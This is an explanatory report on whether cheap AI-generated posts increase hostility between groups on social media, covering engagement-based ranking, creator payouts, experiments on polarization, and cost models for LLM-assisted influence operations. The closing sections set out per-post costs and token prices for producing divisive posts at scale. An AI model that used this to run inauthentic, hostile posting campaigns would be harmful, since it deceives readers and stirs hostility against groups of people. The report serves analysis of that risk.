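# Cheap AI-Generated Content and Hostility Between Groups on Social Media

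## What is out-group animosity content, and what would cheap machine writing change?

Out-group animosity content means posts that express or invite hostility towards a group the intended reader does not belong to, such as a rival party, migrants or a religion. The term comes from social psychology, where a person's out-group is any group they do not consider themselves part of. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, applied it to Facebook and Twitter posts about American politics. People have long written such posts themselves, but anyone can now have a generative model, an AI system that produces text, images, audio or video on request, make them for very little money. A post has an effect only if a ranking system shows it to readers, so cheaper writing does not by itself determine how much hostility people see.

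### One post, from writing to payment

In an invented example, a Facebook page called Millbrook Voices, whose followers mostly vote Republican, publishes a picture of a small girl outside a padlocked library. The caption reads, "Every Democrat on the council voted to shut our library. Of course they did. They'd rather your kids couldn't read." The vote happened as described, but the girl does not exist. A page for Democratic readers could run the same post with "Republican" in place of "Democrat."

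The page's owner made all of this with AI. He asked a large language model, a generative model that produces text, for twenty captions about the library vote, picked one, and had an image model draw the girl. If the image tool attached a provenance marking (a label, watermark or signed metadata recording that AI made the picture), Facebook may be able to read it and tell the reader.

Publishing a post only makes it available for the platform to show. *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, a document from Facebook's parent company, Meta, describes how Facebook selects posts from pages that users may not follow. The system first gathers some of the available public posts, leaving out those that break Meta's rules. It then reads signals about the user's past behaviour, such as how many posts on a given topic they have shared in the past 30 days. Next, it predicts what the user will do with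 each post, including how long they will look at it and whether they will like it, share it, send it to someone privately or click the "X" to dismiss it. Finally, it ranks the posts. This is engagement-based ranking, which orders a feed by the reactions, shares, replies or viewing time that each post is predicted to get.

So a woman in Millbrook who shared two posts about school budgets last week sees a post about the library near the top of her feed. She stops to read it, taps the angry face and writes a comment. The platform then uses her behaviour to make its next predictions.

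X, formerly Twitter, has published its ranking code, which makes the arithmetic easier to see. A model estimates the probability that a given user will take each of some fifteen actions on a post, and X (2026) gives the rule for combining them:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

Likes, replies and reposts carry positive weights, while blocking or muting the author, or reporting the post, carries a negative one. *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, offers an older guide to the sizes of the weights. It quotes the data scientist Jeff Allen's reading of the code that Twitter released in 2023, in which a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets. To use invented probabilities, if the library post has a 4% chance of a like, a 1% chance of a retweet and a 2% chance of a reply, it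 scores 0.02 + 0.01 + 0.54 = 0.57. A photograph of a dog, with a 12% chance of a like, 1% of a retweet and 0.5% of a reply, scores 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.135 = 0.205. The photograph is three times as likely to be liked, but the library post scores higher because people reply to argue with it. Enough blocks and reports would reverse the order. Finding out whether real feeds favour hostility in this way takes evidence beyond the formula.

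A payout programme is a platform scheme that pays creators according to views, engagement or the advertising shown with their posts. Facebook (2026) pays for photographs and plain text as well as video, and bases payment on "qualified views", which exclude repeat views, views shorter than five seconds and views of posts that break its monetization policies. Creators see an approximate rate per thousand qualified views, and payment can vary with the viewers' region. Facebook also tells creators that reactions, comments and shares can widen a post's distribution and so raise its earnings. If the library post collects 90,000 qualified views at an invented rate of 20 cents per thousand, the owner of Millbrook Voices makes $18.

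He needed the woman in Millbrook to look at the post for five seconds, and he has no stake in whether she now thinks worse of Democrats. The people running an influence operation, an organised and usually concealed effort to shift opinion or political behaviour, might publish the same post and care only about what she thinks afterwards. Either kind of operator may use an inauthentic account, one that misrepresents who runs it or where it is run from. Millbrook Voices is an inauthentic account if it presents itself as a group of local parents and its owner lives on another continent, whatever his motive.

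### What the term leaves out

Misinformation is false or misleading content, and hostility is a separate property. The library post is hostile even though its claim about the vote is true. A made-up story that a famous architect designed Millbrook's fountain would be misinformation, but it wouldn't turn people against each other. Falsehood and hostility often occur together, and the imaginary girl in the library post is a small deception inside a true report. But a fact-checker who examined only the voting record would find nothing false in the post.

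The category still has blurred edges. Rathje and colleagues identified posts about the out-group by counting mentions of the other side's politicians and party labels, a method that also catches posts with no insult in them. Among the most shared posts they list from liberal news outlets on Facebook is one announcing, in capital letters, that President Trump had been impeached. It was true and contained no abuse, and whether it *invited* hostility depends on what the outlet expected its readers to feel. Evidence based on word counts is therefore only a loose measure of attacks on an out-group.

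Hate speech, as platforms define it, is much narrower than out-group animosity content. Meta's *Hateful conduct* policy covers direct attacks on people on the basis of protected characteristics, which include race, ethnicity, national origin, religious affiliation, disability, sex and sexual orientation, but not political party. It protects migrants and refugees only from "the most severe attacks", such as comparisons to vermin or claims that they are violent criminals, and explicitly allows criticism of immigration policy. A post can also stir up feeling against a protected group without attacking it. "Another church closes. Guess what opened across the road?" contains no slur, insult or call to exclude anyone. Neither that post nor the library post breaks the rule against hateful conduct, so the rule gives Facebook no reason to make either ineligible for recommendation.

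Policy disagreement is also different from out-group animosity. "Shutting the library saves $90,000 a year and leaves 2,000 children without one, and the council should reverse the decision" takes a side on the same vote, but it gives readers a reason to oppose the closure and no particular reason to despise its supporters. Political scientists similarly distinguish ideological polarization, which is the distance between people's views on policy, from affective polarization, which is dislike and distrust of people on the other political side. Affective polarization can grow even when people's views on policy don't change.

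AI slop is cheap material that people generate with AI and post in bulk to attract attention. It overlaps only partly with the content described above. Plenty of slop shows kittens or improbable cabins in the woods and expresses no hostility toward any group. A campaign can also use a model to write a single careful, vicious post, which nobody would call slop.

### The chain from cost to attitudes

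Whether cheaper posts make the public more hostile depends on five quantities: what a post costs to produce, how many posts operators publish, what share of those posts get distribution (meaning the ranking system shows them to more than a handful of followers), how much hostility people see as a result, and how much that exposure changes their attitudes. Generative models most clearly affect the first. Attitudes change only if each later step responds in turn.

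Lower costs mostly do lead to more posts, but the added posts may be weaker ones. Suppose Millbrook Voices used to pay a freelancer $5 a post. At 20 cents per thousand qualified views, a post had to draw 25,000 of them to break even, so the owner published only posts he expected to do at least that well. With a model, a post costs him five cents and breaks even at 250 views. He will now also publish his weaker ideas, the ones he expects to draw between 250 and 25,000 views. If he can tell good posts from bad in advance, the extra posts add fewer views than their number suggests. But success online is hard to predict. If he can't tell which posts will do well, any of them might draw a large audience, and at five cents each it pays him to publish a great many.

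How the extra volume affects total views depends on the next link. In the invented figures below, the page publishes ten times as many posts in both right-hand columns.

| | Before | Ten times the posts, same audience | Ten times the posts, ten times the audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per post | $5 | 5 cents | 5 cents |
| Posts per month | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share that get distribution | 10% | 1% | 10% |
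| Views per distributed post | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total views per month | 200,000 | 200,000 | 2,000,000 |

Cost falls a hundredfold in both cases, but in one of them readers see no more of Millbrook Voices than before. There are reasons to expect some movement towards the middle column. Each time X fills a feed, it lowers the scores of repeated posts by the same author and then selects only a fixed number of the highest-scoring candidates, so a thousand posts from one account do not get ten times the reach of a hundred. This would limit many accounts posting different material to different audiences much less.

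The last link is attitudes, which researchers commonly measure with a feeling thermometer, a survey scale from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm) on which people rate a group or a politician. In the American National Election Study version that Fiorina reproduces in *What About Affective Polarization?*, 50 means neither warm nor cold. Affective polarization is usually measured as the gap between a person's ratings of their own party and the other party, so someone who gives their own party 75 and the other party 20 has a gap of 55. If a month of library posts lowers the 20 to 18, the gap grows to 57. The gap may also not change at all, because a ranking system that sends hostile posts to the people most likely to react to them will often send them to people whose ratings are already close to the bottom of the scale.

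### Marginal risk and displacement

Social media feeds would contain hostile posts even without generative models, so counting the machine-made ones does not measure the harm that the models do. The relevant measure is marginal risk, the additional harm that occurs because generative models are available. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) made this idea central to its framework for judging the misuse of AI models that anyone can download. Under the framework, an analyst establishes the existing risk and defences before looking for what the models add.

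The estimated effect of cheap machine writing depends on the baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses the risk in the absence of large language models. The baseline needed here is similar, but also excludes image, audio and video models. Other baselines are in use, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts the lack of a shared one among AI developers as a problem. A developer that compares its new model with rivals already on the market will tend to find that it adds little risk, even if all the models together have added a lot. For hostile posts, the right comparison is a world with the same feeds and payout programmes, in which people write the captions, edit the photographs and copy one another's posts. Copying was already nearly free, but models also make new posts cheap, which may matter where a platform favours original material,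 as Facebook says it does.

The main reason a count of machine-made posts can mislead is displacement, in which a machine-made post takes the place of a similar human-made post in a feed, so total exposure to hostility does not rise. Suppose the woman in Millbrook looks at 100 posts in an evening, and before generative models 8 of them attacked the other party. A year later she still looks at 100 and 8 still attack the other party, but software wrote 5 of the 8. Most of the hostility she sees is now machine-made, but the amount has not changed. If the total instead rises to 11, with 6 written by software and 5 by people, then 3 of the machine-made posts have displaced human ones and 3 are additional. The marginal exposure is 3 posts, half the number of machine-made posts.

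It can be negative, since a large volume of AI-generated kitten posts might push human-written attacks out of the feed. The definition also depends on what counts as "similar". If the 5 machine-made posts in the first case are crueller than the ones they replaced, or include a fabricated photograph where the old ones had none, the content has changed even though the total is still 8.

The dispute over how much cheap machine writing matters is largely about which step in this chain fails. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) argue in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* that cost, pace and trial and error limited human-run influence operations, and that AI can help operators overcome all three limits. Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023) argue in *Misinformation reloaded?* that demand limits how much misinformation people consume far more than supply does, and that the bottleneck is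 reaching people, whose attention is finite. Their argument is about misinformation, and it applies to hostility only if people who want hostile posts can already find as many as they care to read.

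## Does engagement-based ranking reward hostility, and does seeing more of it change people?

The complaint that social media rewards hostility combines three claims. People share hostile posts more than other posts; ranking systems show people more hostility than the accounts they follow would; and people who see more of it come to dislike the other side more. Any of these could be true while the others were false. The owner of Millbrook Voices can make money if the first two are true, but an influence operation that aims to make Americans despise one another also needs the third to be true.

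### What people share and click

Rathje and colleagues collected 2,730,215 Facebook and Twitter posts by American news outlets and members of Congress, most of them from 2016 to 2020. They counted the words about each party in each post and used the counts to predict how often the post was shared, controlling for factors such as the account's following and whether the post included a link or picture. Each additional word about the opposing party went with a 67% increase in the odds of a share, which is simplest to read as 67% more shares because the model predicts the logarithm of the share count. The increases multiply, so a post with two such words would get about 1.67 × 1.67 = 2.8 times the shares of a similar post with none.

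Words about the author's own side made no reliable difference to sharing. People shared posts that mentioned only the other side about twice as often as posts that mentioned only the author's side. Each negative word of any kind increased sharing by only 14%, while each word about the other side increased it by 99% for members of Congress and 41% for news outlets. Each word about the other side also roughly doubled the number of angry reactions on Facebook.

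None of this proves that hostility caused the sharing, since the word counts also include plain news about the other side. The accounts belonged to politicians and established outlets, and results may differ for a small page like Millbrook Voices. Share counts also depend on ranking. If Facebook showed a post to more people, more people had the chance to share it, so the 67% reflects both readers' taste and the platform's distribution. Rathje and colleagues acknowledge that they could not see how the two companies' algorithms contributed.

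The reward for hostility also varies over time. Marks, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2025), in *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises*, studied 62,118 Facebook posts by 484 partisan politicians, outlets and commentators between July 5 and July 29, 2024. That period included two crises, the shooting of Donald Trump on July 13 and the end of Joe Biden's re-election campaign on July 21. The researchers improved on word counts by having the language model GPT-4o judge whether each post expressed hostility towards the out-group or solidarity with the in-group, and its judgments agreed well with those of two human coders. The table shows how much more engagement posts with each quality received than posts without it.

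| July 2024 | Republican side: solidarity | Republican side: hostility | Democratic side: solidarity | Democratic side: hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–12, before the shooting | +36% | +43% | +20% | +47% |
| 13–20, after the shooting | +53% | +20% | +3% (not significant) | +55% |
| 21–29, after Biden withdrew | +26% | +51% | +91% | +79% |

Solidarity drew more extra engagement than hostility among Republicans after the shooting and among Democrats after Biden's withdrawal. Hostility drew more in the other four cases, and it drew some extra engagement in all six. Hostile Democratic posts did at least as well after Biden withdrew as before, so solidarity took the lead there without a fall in engagement with hostility. The paper's introduction, however, describes a decline.

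Among pro-Ukrainian posts, solidarity drew more engagement than hostility. Kyrychenko, Brik and colleagues (2024), in *Social identity correlates of social media engagement*, examined such posts before and after Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. After the invasion, posts expressing solidarity drew 92% more engagement on Facebook and 68% more on Twitter, while hostile posts drew 1% more on Facebook and no detectable extra on Twitter. Solidarity had also drawn more engagement than hostility before the invasion. The extra engagement that Americans get for attacking the other side may therefore have a good deal to do with American politics, and an operator who followed the engagement figures would sometimes publish messages of solidarity instead.

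In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) tested experimentally whether abuse causes engagement. They recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension that worked on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube. For two weeks, the extension only recorded what people saw and did. For the next six weeks, it also hid toxic text from a randomly chosen group. Text was hidden if a classifier predicted that at least three in ten readers would call it toxic, meaning rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive people out of a discussion. The extension hid 7% of posts, comments and replies, which lowered the average toxicity score of what this group saw by 73%.

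People in the treated group then used the platforms less. An index that combined time spent, posts viewed, reactions, clicks and similar measures fell by 0.054 standard deviations, about a twentieth of the usual spread in scores. Time on Facebook fell by 1.3 minutes a day, or 9%, and people saw 27% fewer advertisements on Facebook and 6% fewer on Twitter. Some of the lost time went to sites where the extension hid nothing, such as Reddit. The toxicity of their own posts and comments also fell, by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, so seeing abuse seems to make people somewhat more abusive.

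Hiding any posts from a feed built to hold attention could make it hold less, so the researchers ran a separate survey experiment with 4,120 people, in which the researchers chose the posts. Participants who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points (18%) more likely to open the comments, although they earned nothing extra by doing so. There was some evidence that they would also want more money to read hateful posts again, which suggests that people can click on things they would rather not have seen.

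Toxicity is different from out-group animosity. Swearing at a football referee is toxic but need not involve hostility towards another group. The library post contains no insult that a toxicity classifier would be sure to catch, so it might well have stayed on the screen. The experiment shows that rudeness holds attention, which makes it likely, though not certain, that politer hostility does too. Curbing toxic content can also harm users psychologically, according to *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026), which gives greater loneliness as one possible reason and puts the loss at about $158 per treated participant.

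### What ranking adds to people's own choices

A person's feed might be hostile simply because they follow hostile accounts, regardless of how the platform ranks posts. Milli, Carroll and colleagues addressed this in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023, published in PNAS Nexus in 2025) by comparing two versions of the same person's Twitter feed. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each of them, as well as the ten most recent posts from the accounts that person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown.

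Each participant then went through their own set of about twenty posts in random order. For each post, they said which emotions the author expressed, whether the post attacked the author's out-group (if it was political), how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it on Twitter.

The ranked posts expressed more out-group animosity (by 0.24 standard deviations) and more anger (by 0.47) than the chronological ones. Among political posts alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Participants also felt worse about their political out-group after reading the ranked posts (by 0.17 standard deviations) and slightly better about their own side (by 0.08). Because readers' politics may affect which posts they see as hostile, the team also had GPT-4 label the posts, and the results were similar.

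Participants valued the posts in the ranked feed slightly more than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they valued the political posts the algorithm picked less than the political posts in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. Twitter's internal tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed, so the company was gaining time while showing users political posts they liked less.

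Milli and colleagues simulated an alternative that ranks posts by what people say they want. They scored each of a participant's twenty or so posts 1 if the participant wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they didn't, then kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This "stated preference" timeline was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's own, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. If Facebook ranked posts this way, the woman in Millbrook would probably stop seeing Democratic pages that insult Republicans but keep seeing Millbrook Voices.

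How much blame the algorithm deserves depends on why the hostility is in the feed. Some is there because people click on it reflexively, and some because readers, when asked, say they are happy to see the other side attacked. Ranking posts by what users say they want would remove much less of the second kind. When Milli and colleagues broke ties between equally wanted posts by favoring those without animosity, hostility fell a great deal without the feed filling up with posts from the reader's own side. But both simulations had only twenty posts to choose from, so they are limited evidence of what a platform could do with its whole inventory.

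The audit has other limits. It captured the top ten posts at a single moment, and its participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. Ranking had also already affected the chronological feed, because it had helped determine which accounts people came across and followed, and because authors had learned which posts do well. Both would make the chronological feed more hostile than it would otherwise be, so the comparison may understate the long-term effect of ranking.

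Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, made a similar comparison in the summer of 2023, using the first 100 posts in each version of the feed. They measured who wrote the posts and their political leaning, not how hostile they were. Political activists wrote 22% of the posts in the chronological feed and 27% in the algorithmic one. The share from entertainment accounts rose from 42% to 52%, while the share from news outlets fell from 27% to 11%. Conservative posts gained more than liberal ones. The shift from news outlets to activists is at least consistent with an angrier feed. Both audits describe the platform as it was in 2023, when its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement. The code that X published in 2026 predicts about fifteen, so the 0.24 may no longer hold.

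Most of this research is about American political parties, but *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) studies hostility towards India's Muslim minority, in a far larger experiment. An Indian video platform similar to TikTok, which Kalra calls TipTop, replaced the personalized feed with randomly chosen posts for 2 million users and kept it for 6 million others. Kalra then counted the political posts that attacked or threatened Muslims, using the platform's own labels and a toxicity classifier from Google.

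Users with random feeds saw 27% fewer toxic posts over a month, partly because they were bored. They spent 35% less time on the platform and viewed 14% fewer posts overall. By Kalra's averages, toxic posts fell from 19 of 247 posts a month to about 14 of 212, or from roughly 7.7% to 6.6%. The share of posts that were toxic fell by only about 15%, and the rest of the decline came from people scrolling less.

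The averages also hide opposite effects on different users. Users who had previously seen the most toxic posts saw 38 a month with personalized feeds and 49% fewer with random selection. For users who had previously seen the fewest, the number rose from 10 to 13. So the algorithm was showing more hostility than random selection would to people who liked it, and less to others. People who liked toxic posts also made some effort to keep engaging with them. Users with random feeds shared 20% fewer toxic posts in total, but were 18% more likely to share one they had seen. Some of the heaviest viewers moved to other apps.

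A personalized feed can increase the total hostility people see while concentrating it on those who are already hostile, whose attitudes have less room to worsen.

### What exposure does to feelings

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) provides the most direct evidence that hostile posts change feelings. *Science* published the study in 2025 under a different title. In the summer before the 2024 election, the researchers recruited American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans. They accepted only people whose feeds contained at least 5% political or social content, since other feeds would have had few relevant posts to move. The study lasted ten days, and 1,256 people completed it.

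Participants installed a browser extension that intercepted their feed as it loaded and sent it to the researchers' server. There a large language model picked out the political posts and gave each a score from 0 to 8, with one point for each of the following that the text expressed:

- partisan animosity
- support for undemocratic practices
- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
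- opposition to cooperation between the parties
- distrust of other people
- a wish to keep a social distance from the other side
- biased evaluation of politicized facts

The researchers counted a post as expressing "antidemocratic attitudes and partisan animosity" if it scored at least 4, which is a fairly high bar. The library post expresses partisan animosity and perhaps a biased reading of the council's motives, so it could easily score only 2.

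For the first three days, everyone saw their normal feed. For the next seven, the extension changed the treated participants' feeds in two parallel experiments, each with its own control group. In one, which 727 people completed, it moved high-scoring posts so far down that people would see them only after a lot of scrolling. In the other, which 529 people completed, it added high-scoring posts that matched the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds. High-scoring posts had made up 10.6% of what participants saw before the changes. Moving them down reduced exposure by 91.2% compared with the control group, and adding more increased it by 23.1%.

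The day after the experiment, participants rated the other party on the feeling thermometer. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06), and those who had seen more were 2.48 degrees colder than theirs (0.17 to 4.79). Piccardi and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between Democrats and Republicans. They estimate that the two changes are as large as 3 and 3.6 years of the long-term rise in American partisan animosity, respectively.

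That comparison makes the effect sound more certain than it is. Both intervals stop just short of zero, so the true effect could be too small to notice or more than four degrees. The evidence is stronger because the two experiments point in opposite directions, as they should if hostile posts are responsible. Small surveys inserted into the feed during the week, which repeated some of the same questions, also found differences in those directions, of 3.24 degrees warmer and 2.56 degrees colder. About three-quarters of the participants noticed no effect of the extension on their experience, so few of them can have been giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

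People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported about 5 points less anger while using X, on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more reported about 5 points more. By the end of the study, neither group differed from its controls in how often it had felt angry on social media. The coldness towards the other party outlasted the anger, at least until the next day, but nobody measured it after that.

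Participants looked at about 158 posts a day, so 10.6% comes to about 17 hostile posts. The first experiment therefore removed roughly 15 a day and the second added roughly 4, but their effects were about equally large. The added posts may have been more potent because they all suited the reader's politics. The first few hostile posts of the day may also have most of the effect, or the similarity may be due to chance, since the intervals are wide. Dividing the change in degrees by the number of posts therefore does not give a reliable effect per post, and any calculation of what AI-written posts add to hostility has to allow for that.

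The experiment also gave some reason to doubt that hostility increases engagement. Political posts drew more engagement than non-political ones, but among political posts, highly hostile ones did no better than moderate ones. Moving hostile posts up or down the feed also didn't significantly change how long people spent on X or how often they liked and reposted things. This was an exploratory finding in a sample far smaller than the millions of posts that Rathje and colleagues analysed, and the two studies compare different things. Posts in a ranked feed have already been selected for predicted engagement, so the comparison leaves out moderate posts that were predicted to do poorly. Still, Piccardi and colleagues' result suggests that some of the apparent reward for hostility is a reward for political content.

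### The experiments that found little or nothing

Several larger experiments had already found no detectable effect on people's feelings about the other party. Around the 2020 presidential election, academics working with Meta altered the Facebook and Instagram feeds of people who had agreed to take part. One experiment replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one. Others removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) lists the results together, and none of the four changes had a detectable effect on polarization. The chronological feed did change how much political content people saw, and it made them use the platforms less.

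Kalra found much the same in India. A survey of more than 8,000 users after the experiment found no detectable difference in political attitudes between people with random feeds and everyone else, and it was large enough to rule out differences of five percentage points.

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that such experiments might be testing the wrong change, because nearly all of them switch an algorithm off for people who have used it for years. X let its users choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so the researchers could also test the effect of switching the algorithm on. They randomly assigned active American users to one feed or the other for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the study.

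Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted people's political opinions to the right, while switching the other way had no effect on them. People who moved to the algorithmic feed gave higher priority to issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, were more likely to call the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, and took a more pro-Kremlin view of the war in Ukraine. Together, these attitudes shifted by 0.12 standard deviations.

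Gauthier and colleagues propose that the algorithm's effect persists after it is switched off because it changes whom people follow. People who moved to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists, whose posts would still appear in a chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had moved to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not. (People who choose a chronological feed may also differ from other users in ways the researchers could not measure.) A null result from switching an algorithm off is therefore weak evidence that it never had an effect.

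The feed changed people's opinions about Trump and Ukraine, but this does not support the claim about hostility. Switching the algorithm on or off did not change affective polarization, which is how much Democrats and Republicans dislike one another.

Between September 2024 and February 2025, Stray and colleagues ran the largest experiment that has tried to change people's feelings by changing their feeds. They held a competition for alternative ranking algorithms, chose three entries and added two of their own. For each of 9,386 Americans, a browser extension either applied one of the five algorithms to their Facebook, Reddit and X feeds or left the feeds unaltered. One algorithm promoted posts that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning. A second did the same and also demoted insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones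 that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth replaced them with posts that went against party stereotypes, and the fifth added news from 95 credible outlets.

On average, the five new algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's ratings of the two parties fell by 1.5 degrees. Stray and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in the study by Piccardi and colleagues, but the 2.1 is a change in warmth towards the other party alone, whereas some of the 1.5 came from people cooling towards their own. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on empathy between the parties or on support for partisan violence. Many people also dropped out, and only 3,739 responded to the final survey, although those who left did not differ noticeably from those who stayed.

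It is unclear how much of the 1.5 degrees has to do with hostility. Promoting constructive posts had no significant effect by itself, while promoting them and demoting toxic ones did. The difference between those two algorithms was well within the range of chance, so it is weak evidence that hostility mattered. Adding news worked just as well without targeting hostile posts.

More surprisingly, changing the ranking led people to spend 0.32 minutes more a day on X, though they spent less time on Facebook (by 0.37 minutes) and Reddit (by 0.2). If X's original ranking had already maximized the time people spent there, any change should have reduced it. This is a reason to be careful with the common assumption that platforms profit from every hostile post they promote.

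### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement is probably due to how much hostility each experiment removed. Piccardi and colleagues removed about 15 hostile posts a day and left the rest of the feed alone. In India, the random feed removed about 5 a *month* for the average user, so a change in anyone's politics would have been surprising. A chronological feed falls somewhere in between, but it also changes many other things. On X, it shows more journalism, less entertainment and fewer activists, and the effects of these changes may cancel out.

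The participants also differed. Piccardi and colleagues deliberately chose partisans with political feeds, during an election campaign in which a candidate was shot. Kalra studied ordinary users of an entertainment app at a calm time. Hostile posts probably matter more to the first group, and the two-degree effect is an estimate for people like them, not for Facebook users in general.

Timing only partly explains why the studies' results differ. Piccardi and colleagues asked people within a day how they felt, while the Meta researchers asked after weeks or months, when a brief effect could have faded. But a feed that stays hostile keeps renewing the effect. Stray and colleagues still found a difference after months of continuous treatment, and they argue that users generally finish adjusting to a new algorithm in about three months.

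A study that finds "no detectable effect" may still have missed a small one. The estimates from Gauthier and colleagues for partisanship and affective polarization imply a margin of error of a few hundredths of a standard deviation either way. That is precise enough to rule out a large effect of X's algorithm, but not one as small as the 0.027 that Stray and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the two studies built their indices differently, but most of these results can be true together. Large changes in exposure to hostile posts seem to shift the feelings of politically engaged Americans by a degree or two out of 100, and switching from one ordinary feed to another seems to shift them by less than researchers can reliably measure.

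These experiments all changed what some users saw without changing the incentives of the people who write posts. When 1% of TipTop's users got random feeds, no creator had any reason to post differently. Kalra counts this as a strength of the design, because it isolates what the viewers do. But a platform that changes its ranking for everyone also changes which posts it rewards. People who see attacks succeed will write more of them, and the additional posts will also reach chronological feeds and control groups, so comparing users can't detect their effect. Stray and colleagues think that these incentives could matter more than the direct effect on readers that they measured. Leaving out the response of writers matters most for cheap content, because the strength of that response depends partly on how much time and money it takes to produce whatever the ranking favours.

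## How much cheaper do generative models make a divisive post?

A large language model cuts the cost of writing a short post by roughly 70% if a person checks every draft, and by about 98% if nobody does. Both figures follow from *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (Musser, 2023), the first public attempt to model what an influence operation pays for text with and without such a model. Musser's prices are three years old, though, and writing is only part of the cost of putting a post in front of people.

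### What a person costs and what a machine costs

A human-written post costs w/L, where w is the writer's hourly wage and L is the number of posts they write in an hour. Musser took both numbers from press reports about Russian operations, mainly the Internet Research Agency, a St Petersburg company that ran fake social media accounts. Wages ranged from $1.41 to $9.53 an hour and output from 5 to 25 posts an hour, so the cost of a post ranged from about $0.06 ($1.41/25) to $1.91 ($9.53/5). Musser treated every value in each range as equally likely, which gave an average cost of $0.44 per post.

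The $0.44 average combines two rather different jobs. Cyber Front Z, a group apparently linked to the agency, offered wages near the bottom of the range in 2022 and wanted 200 comments per shift, so each comment cost it roughly 10 cents. The agency itself paid better in 2014 and 2015 and expected only five or six tweets an hour from people who ran Twitter accounts, so each tweet cost about 50 cents to $2. The average is a reasonable middle figure, but few real posts may have cost close to it.

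With a language model, the worker reads drafts instead of writing posts. The cost now depends on three more quantities:

- α, the review speed-up, is how many times faster a person can request and check a draft than write a post.
- p, the usable share, is the proportion of drafts that the operator can publish, perhaps after a light edit.
- IC, the inference cost, is the price of running the model to produce one draft.

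Each draft costs w/(αL) in the reviewer's time and IC for the model. The operator also pays for the drafts that go in the bin, so the sum has to be divided by p:

cost of a reviewed machine post = (w/(αL) + IC) / p

Suppose a human-written post costs $0.44, a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, a draft costs one cent to generate, and three drafts in four are usable. Review costs $0.44/5 = $0.088 per draft, and generation brings that to $0.098. Dividing by 0.75 to account for unusable drafts gives about $0.13 per usable post, so the operator saves 70%. Without review, a post costs one cent.

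The model is cheaper than a human writer when (w/(αL) + IC)/p is less than w/L. IC is usually small compared with the wage, so we can ignore it for a rough answer. Cancelling w/L from both sides then leaves α > 1/p. If a reviewer works five times as fast as a writer, the model stays cheaper until the reviewer rejects four out of five drafts.

Musser assumed that α, how many times faster a person can review a draft than write one, was equally likely to fall anywhere from 2 to 10. The break-even value of p, the share of drafts that are usable, is about 1/α, which averages 0.20 over that range, and inference adds about 0.04. A model therefore starts to save money, on average, once about a quarter of its drafts are usable. The 95% interval runs from 0.12 to 0.51, and nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty about α. Musser based the range for α on studies of programmers using coding assistants,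 which are a poor guide to how fast someone can check insults about a rival party. Raising p can also lower α, because a reviewer who edits more heavily can make more drafts usable but gets through fewer of them.

The savings from generative models are modest for a government and seem unlikely to decide whether it runs a campaign. Musser estimates that a campaign of ten million posts would save about $3 million if 75% of drafts were usable, with a 95% interval from $430,000 to $9.4 million. Only Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey appear to have posted that much in the data Twitter released on operations it had removed between 2018 and 2021. By comparison, public contracts suggest that governments paid private firms at least $60 million for influence operations in less than two years.

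### Text prices in late 2026

AI companies charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word, and Musser assumed 40 tokens per post. In 2023, OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for GPT-4, so the text of a post cost about a quarter of a cent. The example above uses one cent to allow for operators who run a model less efficiently on their own computers.

The table repeats the calculation with prices from OpenAI's *Flagship models*, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* and DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing*. Its last column adds 500 tokens of instructions and 1,000 tokens of reasoning, the text many current models generate before they answer.

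| Model | Price per million output tokens | 1,000 posts, text alone | 1,000 posts, with instructions and reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | $60 | $2.40 | not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50 | $2.00 | $57 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $40 | $1.60 | $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.03 | $0.80 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.02 | $0.57 |

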